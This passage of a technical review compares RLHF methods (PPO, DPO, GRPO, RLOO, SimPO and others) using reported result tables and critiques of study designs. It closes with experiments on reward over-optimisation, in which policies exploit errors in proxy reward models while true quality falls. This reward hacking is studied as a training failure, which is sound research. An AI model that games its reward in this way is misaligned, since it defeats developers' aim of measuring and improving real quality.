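Policy gradients have trouble with old samples. The Tülu 3 developers made fewer passes over each batch to keep their largest model stable. Ritter and colleagues cite Jiacai Liu and colleagues (2025), who measured the KL divergence between the generator and the trainer during GRPO runs. Sudden rises in that divergence contributed to instability and collapse.

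The usual correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by the ratio of its probability under the trainer to its probability under the generator. If a token has a probability of 0.30 under the trainer and 0.20 under the generator, its term is multiplied by 1.5, which corrects for the generator producing it too rarely. If the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0001, the term is multiplied by 200, and that one token can dominate the update.

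Developers therefore limit or discard extreme cases. Most asynchronous systems cap the weights. According to Ritter and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training drops whole responses that have become unlikely under the current policy, while Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, remove individual tokens whose ratios are too high or too low. Each measure reduces noise but makes the correction less accurate, and each adds a threshold to tune.

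Developers can also reduce the mismatch at its source by changing the numerical format or rewriting the generation software so that it computes the same probabilities as the trainer. Ritter and colleagues object that this slows generation down. It also cannot help with samples that are stale because the policy has changed since generating them.

OAPL's GRPO baseline had only the first of these repairs, token weighting, and needed little of it because its samples were at most one update old. It also had no KL penalty towards the generator. The simplified GRPO that Cao and colleagues analysed has such a penalty and amounts to a regression very close to OAPL's. Running that version with parameters copied to the generator every 50 updates would show whether OAPL's stability comes from its specific regression or from the penalty and less frequent copying.

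## Head-to-head comparisons of the methods

In most of the stability experiments, researchers tested their own new method against baselines they had set up themselves. In other studies, researchers applied policy-gradient and direct preference methods to the same starting model and task to find out which gives the better model. The resulting rankings conflict, sometimes on the same dataset, and differences in set-up explain much of the conflict. These studies rarely include reward regression and mainly compare PPO and its relatives with DPO and its variants.

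### PPO and DPO on the same dialogue data

Ahmadian and colleagues set out to show that policy-gradient methods simpler than PPO are good enough for language models. They trained Pythia-6.9B on the TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful & Harmless dialogues (HH), and Llama-7B on HH only. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's reference answers.

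| Method | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, HH (Pythia) | Win rate, HH (Llama) | Average tokens, HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
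| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

REINFORCE here treats the whole response as one action and uses the running average of past rewards as its baseline. The vanilla policy gradient treats each token as an action and uses a learned baseline, which amounts to PPO with lambda = 1 and no clipping. RAFT samples several responses and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward.

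RLOO's win rate was 10 to 32 points higher than PPO's, and its lead over DPO ranged from 11 points on TL;DR to 2 on HH with Llama. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. On HH with Pythia, RLOO did better with two samples per prompt than with four, which also suggests that gaps of a few points mean little.

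RLOO made better use of its samples than RAFT. With two samples per prompt, it matched or beat RAFT with four on two of the three tests and was about a point behind on the third. RAFT learns only from the top-ranked answer to each prompt, so a ranking error can make it imitate a poor one. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's training reward fell much further than RLOO's at the two higher noise levels.

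PPO's 32% win rate on HH with Llama may largely reflect a run that ended up with very short answers, rather than a weakness of the method. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens (last column of the table), and the win rate in this setting rises with every increase in answer length up to about 60 tokens. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model wrote a single sentence about muscle soreness or injury, while the RLOO models added advice to stretch gradually. GPT-4 had to choose the more helpful answer, and a judge may reasonably prefer the advice. Length does not fully explain the win rates, however, since DPO's answers were far longer than any others and won no more often than RLOO's.

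Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on HH with Llama-2-7B. They scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. PPO scored 0.718, DPO 0.611 and the fine-tuned starting model 0.532. GPT-4 also compared PPO and DPO on 100 test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO won 30, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur about one time in five. Human judges also favored PPO, preferring it in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

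The value of lambda may explain why PPO fared so differently in the two studies. The strength of the KL penalty does not, since both set beta to 0.1 on HH. Xu and colleagues used lambda = 1, the setting at which Ahmadian and colleagues found the highest training reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues tested Llama on HH, the vanilla policy gradient's win rate was 20 points higher than PPO's. A lower lambda is the most likely cause of that gap, since switching off clipping made little difference to the reward curves. Xu and colleagues also trained PPO for longer, making five passes over the prompts in batches of 512, while Ahmadian and colleagues made two passes in batches of 2,048. For the same number of prompts, Xu and colleagues therefore processed ten times as many batches. Their learning rate for the policy was also ten times as high.

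A comparison outside these two studies also suggests that PPO's result depends heavily on who implements it. PPO's win rate on TL;DR is 10 points lower here than in a separate experiment by Shengyi Huang and colleagues with a Pythia model of the same size, a gap as large as RLOO's lead over PPO in the table.

### The PPO settings that mattered for code

Xu and colleagues also tested which details make PPO work. They started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The code tasks came from APPS and CodeContests, two collections of competitive programming problems with test cases. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k programs solves.

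| Version | HH, OpenAssistant score | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

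Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. In these code tasks a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and none otherwise, so the raw advantages could be large and uneven. Without normalisation, PPO made the model much worse on APPS, but with it the trained model roughly matched the starting model.

Large batches help when success is rare. If one program in 100 passes, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no correct program, while a batch of 512 has a 0.6% chance. In a batch with no successes, every program gets the same reward, and the policy learns almost nothing about how to solve the problems.

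The third change makes the reference model an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters, so that it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but no longer ties it to the original model. This resembles the reference resets in REBEL and OAPL and probably helped for the same reason, which is that a good solution to a hard problem may be very unlikely under the original model.

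On dialogue, all three changes together raised PPO's score by only 0.012, and the basic version already beat DPO by almost 0.1. The changes therefore cannot explain why PPO succeeded on HH in this study and failed in the other. On code, however, PPO either halves the starting model's score or clearly improves on it depending on these changes, so a careless PPO baseline could make a comparison misleading.

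The gap between PPO and DPO was widest on CodeContests. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 10 that had passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the starting model and 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. After one training pass over correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems. This training collapse is consistent with the proof by Xu and colleagues that DPO's loss can favour responses outside the data.

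However, DPO clearly improved LeetCode results in the experiments by Matrenok and colleagues. Xu and colleagues tuned DPO's batch size and ran a small separate test of beta, but kept its learning rate fixed. They gave PPO the three improvements above, trained it for up to 16 passes over the problems, and chose its best checkpoint on validation data. More tuning might have kept DPO from collapsing.

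### How much depends on the data

DPO also depended more on its starting point. On APPS with a 13B model, DPO solved 12.8% of problems when it started from a model already fine-tuned on programs like those in the data, but only 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model. From the same two starting points, PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8%. A pretrained model is unlikely to produce the programs in the preference pairs, so the pairs contain little information about what the model would write. PPO scores the model's own programs and can correct them even after a poor start.

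Bad data also hurts PPO, because its reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO trains on. When Xu and colleagues trained both methods on only one subset of HH, PPO kept 38% of its gain over the starting model on the OpenAssistant score, and DPO kept 14%.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for policy training. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. The algorithm had the second-largest effect, with PPO beating DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. Larger reward models brought gains of up to 5% in maths but little elsewhere, and extra prompts mattered least.

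Each "up to" figure is the best case for that factor, so the order could differ for a team whose data are already good and whose reward model is weak. In a careful comparison on general tasks, PPO's advantage was about one percentage point, far smaller than the gaps seen when DPO collapsed on CodeContests or PPO collapsed on HH. Large gaps between the families may therefore come from unusual tasks or poor settings more often than from the loss functions.

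In one of their DPO experiments, Pan and colleagues raised the quality of both the preferred and rejected responses while keeping the quality gap between them constant, and the results improved. Therefore, if DPO is trained on an old dataset with mediocre preferred answers while PPO uses a reward model that can score much better ones, comparing the two tests the data as much as the algorithm.

### Fresh data or a different loss

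PPO differs from offline DPO both in its loss and in learning from responses that the policy has just written. Running DPO on fresh responses helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Xu and colleagues did this with iterative DPO, which scored 0.678 on HH on the OpenAssistant scale, closing 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. In 100 direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36 times and iterative DPO 28 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

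This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because iterative DPO changed both the responses and the source of the labels, with a reward model replacing the human annotators. The size of the improvement also depends on the evaluator. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset, offline and iterative DPO each won 55% of comparisons, and PPO won 57%.

On code, iterative DPO did worse than the starting model at every size, although test cases gave it almost perfect labels.

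| Method, APPS introductory problems (pass@5) | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 13B | Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% |

At 7B, PPO did not improve on the starting model, despite the paper's claim that PPO beat the other methods in every case. The DPO pairs in this test were also less on-policy than the name suggests. The starting model wrote five programs per problem, and when none was correct, the preferred response was a solution from the dataset. On hard problems, DPO therefore compared a correct program from the dataset with an incorrect one from the model. PPO never had to learn from programs that its own policy was very unlikely to write.

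Tang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of fresh data more directly in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. With the same kind of loss, online training did clearly better than offline training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap on its own, and making the policy larger did not close it. The gap also persisted with a loss that did not contrast two responses.

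They found that offline training produced policies that were better than online-trained ones at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the scores the model gives the two responses, so a model can learn to rank the pairs in the dataset without learning to write good responses.

If policy-gradient methods outperform DPO because they train on fresh responses, DPO should catch up when its data is fresh too. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using maths problems that a program can check and open-ended instructions that a reward model scores. They compared GRPO with three versions of DPO: offline, trained on a fixed set of responses; semi-online, trained on responses from a copy of the policy that was updated only at intervals; and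 online, trained on responses from the current policy. Semi-online and online DPO performed about as well as GRPO and converged similarly, and all three did much better than offline DPO.

The result for semi-online training is useful in practice because it means the samples need not be perfectly fresh, which is consistent with OAPL's success on stale samples. It also makes it less likely that the DPO loss itself caused the failures on APPS, since DPO could match GRPO on maths problems once it learned from recent samples of its own policy. But it does not show that DPO works as well in its original form, which takes less compute because it doesn't generate or score samples during training.

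Pan and colleagues cite two studies in which relying heavily on fresh samples from the model itself made DPO training unstable and sharply lowered performance.

### Sweeps over many algorithms

Comparisons of two or three methods leave out most of DPO's many variants, one of which might do better. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 algorithms over about 3,500 runs. They varied the tasks, rewards and hyperparameters, so the ranking depends less on one lucky configuration. However, Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that they tested only one model size.

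Li compared algorithms across model sizes in about 240 runs, using oxRL, a software framework that keeps everything except the loss the same wherever possible. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the training problems were school arithmetic questions from the GSM8K dataset. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's reference solutions. The direct preference methods used pairs of answers that the models had generated themselves, and GRPO generated fresh answers.

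| Method | 1.5B, strict matching | 7B, strict matching | 7B, flexible matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | not run | not run |

SimPO ranked last at 1.5B and first at 7B, which Li presents as a complete reversal caused by model size. But the reversal depends on how the answers are marked. Strict matching accepts a number only in the prescribed format, while flexible matching looks for it elsewhere in the text. Under flexible matching at 7B, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth of five. SimPO's strict score is almost 5 points higher than its flexible score. Li attributes this to excellent formatting, but good formatting alone should give equal scores under both rules.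 The gap suggests that the model often gave the right answer in the prescribed format and then wrote another number, which the flexible rule picked up.

Even under strict matching, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points at 7B. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points if the two sets of errors are independent. The study does not show how much the lead would change in another training run. Li found that a fault in the training software fed the data in the same order for every random seed, so repeated runs of the same method were identical. Li did corrected runs at 1.5B and 3B but not at 7B.

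The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated the whole model. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B, which makes LoRA an unlikely cause of the reversal but does not rule it out at 7B. GRPO ran only at 0.5B and 1.5B, so the reversal at 7B was among offline methods, and the study cannot show whether an online method would still have led at that size.

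The 3B results are a reason to be more cautious about strict matching. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18% but lowered the flexible score to 44%. With DPO and SimPO, the flexible score fell to 43% and 41%. The trained models were little or no better at following the required format, and markedly worse at giving the right number anywhere in the answer.

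GRPO's first place at 1.5B is better supported, because its 3.6-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is several times the spread across seeds. It also beat DPO by 8.9 points, but GRPO learned from answers it generated during training and DPO from a fixed set. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this difference in data could produce the same gap even if the two losses were equivalent. The gap is therefore not evidence against the argument by Wu and colleagues (2025) that GRPO and DPO are equivalent, although Li treats it as partial evidence. At 0.5B, GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%, perhaps because a model that small writes too few correct answers to learn from.

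Two other variants of GRPO did much worse. One of them, CISPO, scored 0.15% at 0.5B parameters and 5.2% at 1.5B, far below the starting models. Clipping applied to 73–85% of the data and the KL divergence was no longer a valid number, which suggests a fault in the settings or the code at least as much as a weakness in the algorithm.

The methods showed almost no differences when the models were tested on tasks they were not trained on. At 1.5B parameters, five of the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, although they differed by 19 points on GSM8K. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. These runs support that conclusion, but none of them trained on MATH, and the choice could matter a great deal there if the models learned from such problems.

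### None of the DPO variants won

The largest part of the study compares plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds each. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changes to the loss make a difference of about one percentage point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

The data support a weaker claim than that the differences are about one point, because the experiment could not confirm even a 4-point improvement. With 19 comparisons, a few will look good by luck, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 for each instead of the usual 0.05. DPO's results varied by 2.3 points across seeds, and neither ORPO's lead of 4.1 points (p = 0.013) nor DPOP's lead of 3.9 points (p = 0.019) met the threshold. In the corrected three-seed runs, DPO's standard deviation was only 0.6 points, and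 with that little variation ORPO's lead would have passed.

Twelve of the 20 methods finished with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which again points to the seed fault, yet the table puzzlingly shows a noticeable spread in accuracy for every method. Until somebody repeats the sweep, the list of winners and the finding of no winners both deserve some doubt.

The two leading variants, ORPO and DPOP, both protect against likelihood displacement. ORPO does this through its fine-tuning term, and DPOP by penalising a fall in the preferred response's probability. Keeping that response likely is clearly useful in arithmetic, where it is usually a correct solution. Supervised fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of good solutions, also beat DPO at 1.5B.

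The rewards in these experiments come from checking a number, not from a learned reward model. The results are therefore weak evidence about tone, helpfulness or refusals, where people's preferences are noisy and a policy can exploit errors in the reward. One person designed and ran the whole study, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

### Small changes and one collapse in chat models

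Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on chat data. They trained three models already tuned to follow instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, on versions of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the trained models' answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
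|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Each score is an average over 80 answers. If individual scores vary by two or three points, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so only the ORPO-trained models clearly differ from their starting models. The table gives no basis for ranking PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and SimPO. ORPO severely degraded the Llama model in every category of question and substantially degraded Qwen.

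Sinha and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how training changes the models internally. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. For Llama, the best probe was right 84% of the time before alignment. Afterward, it was right 96% of the time with KTO, 95% with GRPO, 85% with PPO and SimPO, 80% with DPO and 79% with ORPO.

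Sinha and colleagues interpret these changes as characteristic of the methods, with KTO and GRPO strengthening the model's representation of preferences and DPO and ORPO degrading it. But the link to behaviour is weak. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy and KTO raised it, yet DPO scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. The researchers also used different versions of the dataset for the methods and took the probes' examples from the matching version, so the data may explain some of the differences. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the model's internal structure because these short LoRA runs changed the model very little.

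### Why the rankings change

ORPO came first of 20 in one study and last of six in another, so its rank depends on more than its loss function. The learning rate probably contributed. Li used a rate of 0.000001 for every method, while Sinha and colleagues used 0.000005 for ORPO, ten times their rate for DPO, SimPO and KTO. But SmolLM3-3B's performance barely fell at that higher rate, so the rate does not explain everything. The data may matter too. ORPO trains a model to imitate the preferred responses as well as rank them. Imitation helps when those responses are correct solutions that the model wrote itself, but may hurt when they are chat answers from elsewhere that are no better than the model's own.

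SimPO's results also depend on settings that look minor. Its target margin between the preferred and rejected responses, measured in average log-probability per token, is γ/beta. The oxRL runs used beta = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which gives a margin of 5, so a typical token of the preferred response has to be about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. Sinha and colleagues used beta = 2 and γ = 1, which requires a factor of only 1.6. With the oxRL settings, the loss keeps pushing at almost constant strength on every pair, and there is no reference model to restrain the policy. A different beta might have changed SimPO's last place at 1.5B or its first place at 7B.

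Using the same settings for every method therefore doesn't give each a fair chance. Beta means something different in DPO, SimPO and PPO, and a learning rate that suits one method may make another fail. Giving each method an equal tuning budget, as Matrenok and colleagues did, is fairer. Li objects that most developers use default settings and that tuning 20 variants would cost too much. Both points are reasonable, but testing defaults mainly shows which method has good defaults for that task.

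How much a poor choice of method hurts performance depends on the task. On dialogue, a model that already answers well can keep most of its quality through a mediocre training run, and judges may disagree about whether it improved. Code and maths expose damage that a chat benchmark can hide, since one broken line is enough to make a program fail its tests. They also favour online methods, because a policy that explores gets a reliable signal whenever it finds a new correct solution.

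The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. On HH, PPO was well ahead of DPO under one evaluator, but the two differed only slightly under another. On GSM8K, whether SimPO or DPO scored higher depended on the rule used to extract the answer. Rankings can still be valid despite these disagreements, but a lead of a few points under one judge is too little evidence to choose a method for a different use.

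Model size also matters, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. PPO's margin over the starting model on introductory APPS problems rose from −0.6 points at 7B to 2.7 at 13B and 5.8 at 34B, which suggests that larger models gain more from exploring. Tang and colleagues found that a larger policy did not remove the disadvantage of offline training. In the oxRL runs, the ranking of offline methods changed between 1.5B and 7B, and the starting model's score more than doubled over the same range. At 7B, supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions added only 0.6 points, perhaps because the model could already write solutions as good as those in the dataset. Preference pairs from the model's own answers could still improve it, so DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning at that size may come as much from the source of the data as from the loss.

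## Experiments on reward hacking with a known true reward

Judges and benchmarks rank trained models differently, and they rarely show when further training stopped helping. Some researchers avoid this problem by treating a strong reward model's score, the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They use this model instead of human labellers to pick the better response in each pair. They then train a weaker reward model, the proxy, on those choices and train the policy on the proxy alone. As the policy moves away from its starting point, they score its answers with both reward models and look for over-optimisation, where the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls.

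### Curves for PPO and best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which they kept for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion.

They optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n and equals 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

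One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score (0.23), and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score (0.90), but its gold score was −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward gained since the start was approximately

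best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
PPO: d × (a − b × log d).

Here a describes the early benefit of optimisation and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. The following table uses made-up coefficients, with a = 1 for both methods, b = 0.25 for best-of-n and b = 0.5 for PPO.

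| KL divergence | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 16 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 55 | out of reach | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n performs best with about 147 answers per prompt. For any coefficients of the curves, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, while PPO does so at 7.4 times. PPO therefore declines more gradually, which gives a developer more room for error in deciding when to stop.

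Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The two curves are a poor basis for ranking the methods, though. PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in many ways that are unrelated to reward. When plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

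Larger proxies had a lower b, so the policy could be optimized further before quality fell. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. On held-out pairs, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

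Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since the gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started with a higher score and gained less. Two sizes are a weak basis for predicting the behavior of much larger policies.

### More labels and repeated rounds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and tested how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, for M from 600 to 300,000.

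The peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M. Using log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Larger training sets also contained more prompts, and at M = 600 the proxy had learned from answers to only two.

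Their theory gives an upper limit on the gold reward that any policy can gain. When true quality varies between responses with standard deviation σ, and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM), extra movement brings no further benefit. Aouad and colleagues suggest that developers let the KL limit grow with the data at this rate, so 500 times as many comparisons would justify about 6 more units of KL divergence.

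The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why quality falls. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate of quality given the labels, and a policy that optimises such an estimate never loses gold reward by moving further from its starting point. A decline like the one in the 2022 curves requires a proxy that systematically overestimates the quality of some responses.

Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model before continuing to train the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the PPO formula gives an extra gold gain of b × d × log k. In the example above, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24.

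That forecast is probably too optimistic. Short rounds lie close to d = 0, where the fitted PPO curve is infinitely steep, which its developers acknowledge is unlikely to be right. The formula also implies that quality would grow without limit as the number of rounds increased. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Wolf and colleagues (2025) for the finding that over-optimisation persists under iterated RLHF.

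### How direct methods over-optimise

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it might seem immune. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it isn't. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of beta. SLiC's loss on a pair is

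max(0, 1 − beta × margin),

so it stops pushing on a pair once the margin reaches 1/beta. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset for 256 test posts.

For all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a small beta, which let the models move further from the reference model, the 6.9B models did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. That is about 180 updates at a batch size of 128, so quality peaked soon after the learning rate finished its 150-update warmup. The true peak may have come earlier, because the researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints in each run.

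At the same beta, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did from theirs, reached lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9B model lost less quality as KL divergence grew, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Models trained with IPO generally moved less than those trained with DPO or SLiC at the same beta. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, even though SLiC, unlike DPO, stops widening the margin between the two responses in a pair once it is large enough. Stopping is evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation, and IPO may have lost less quality because it also reduces the margin when it exceeds the target.

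Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to these losses not constraining responses that are missing from the data. Because the policy also serves as its own implicit reward, it becomes more likely to produce such a response if it overrates it.

In a toy experiment, a recurrent network was trained to choose among three actions at each step, first from three example sequences and then from a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data. DPO's results varied widely between repeats, as expected if many different policies minimize the loss equally well.

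The early peak is evidence against the simplest form of overfitting, because no pair had appeared more than once by then. But a model can still generalise badly from pairs it has seen once. When one network serves as both policy and reward, generalising badly from its pairs is the same as exploiting an error in its reward, so this kind of overfitting is not distinct from reward hacking.

The usual training metrics did not reveal the decline. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs was clearly related to win rate. The implicit reward tracked answer length more closely in the smaller models, but length was only part of the cause, since adding a length penalty to DPO did not stop over-optimisation.

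Rafailov and colleagues found that the PPO formula also fitted the win rates of direct methods. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit does not show that direct methods follow PPO's curve rather than best-of-n's. The design is weaker than Gao, Schulman and Hilton's because GPT-4 judged the summaries but humans had labelled the training pairs, so some of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and the labellers'. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, but the same rise and fall appeared across many runs, and also with Gemma-2-2B on the Helpful & Harmless data.

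### The likelihood of preferred answers

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the best models were often those in which the probability of the preferred responses had fallen somewhat. Tracking this probability may therefore not be a reliable way to detect trouble, even though the problem of likelihood displacement suggests that it should stay high.

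One study trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings of each. A closed reward model scored their answers to 433 prompts against those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best checkpoints had intermediate values, rather than the highest, for both the probability of preferred responses and the gap between preferred and rejected ones.

Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which win rates first rose as preferred summaries became less likely and fell only later. Some displacement can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the task. Shi and colleagues found that models with higher likelihoods recalled facts better on two question-answering tests. When a question has only one right answer, there is little reason to move probability to alternatives.

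They also propose two warning signs that a developer can monitor during training. The first is a fall in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. Suppose the token from the preferred response has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. As training moves probability to the alternative, entropy rises to 1 bit when both are at 0.5, then falls back to 0.47 when the alternative reaches 0.9. A fall after a rise therefore suggests that other tokens have become more likely than the preferred one. With DPO and IPO, entropy often changed direction at about the same time as the quality score.

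With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising as quality fell, but the combined probability of the top ten tokens dropped, so the policy was more likely to pick an odd token, such as one from another language. Both signs take little compute to measure. However, the evidence for them comes from the same runs in which they were first noticed, and the reward model that scored the answers was not the source of the training labels. A developer would have to confirm the signs on a new model before using them to decide when to stop a run.

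### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on the settings. If it holds more widely, beta determines how far the policy has moved by the end of a run, but does not improve the gold score at a given distance.

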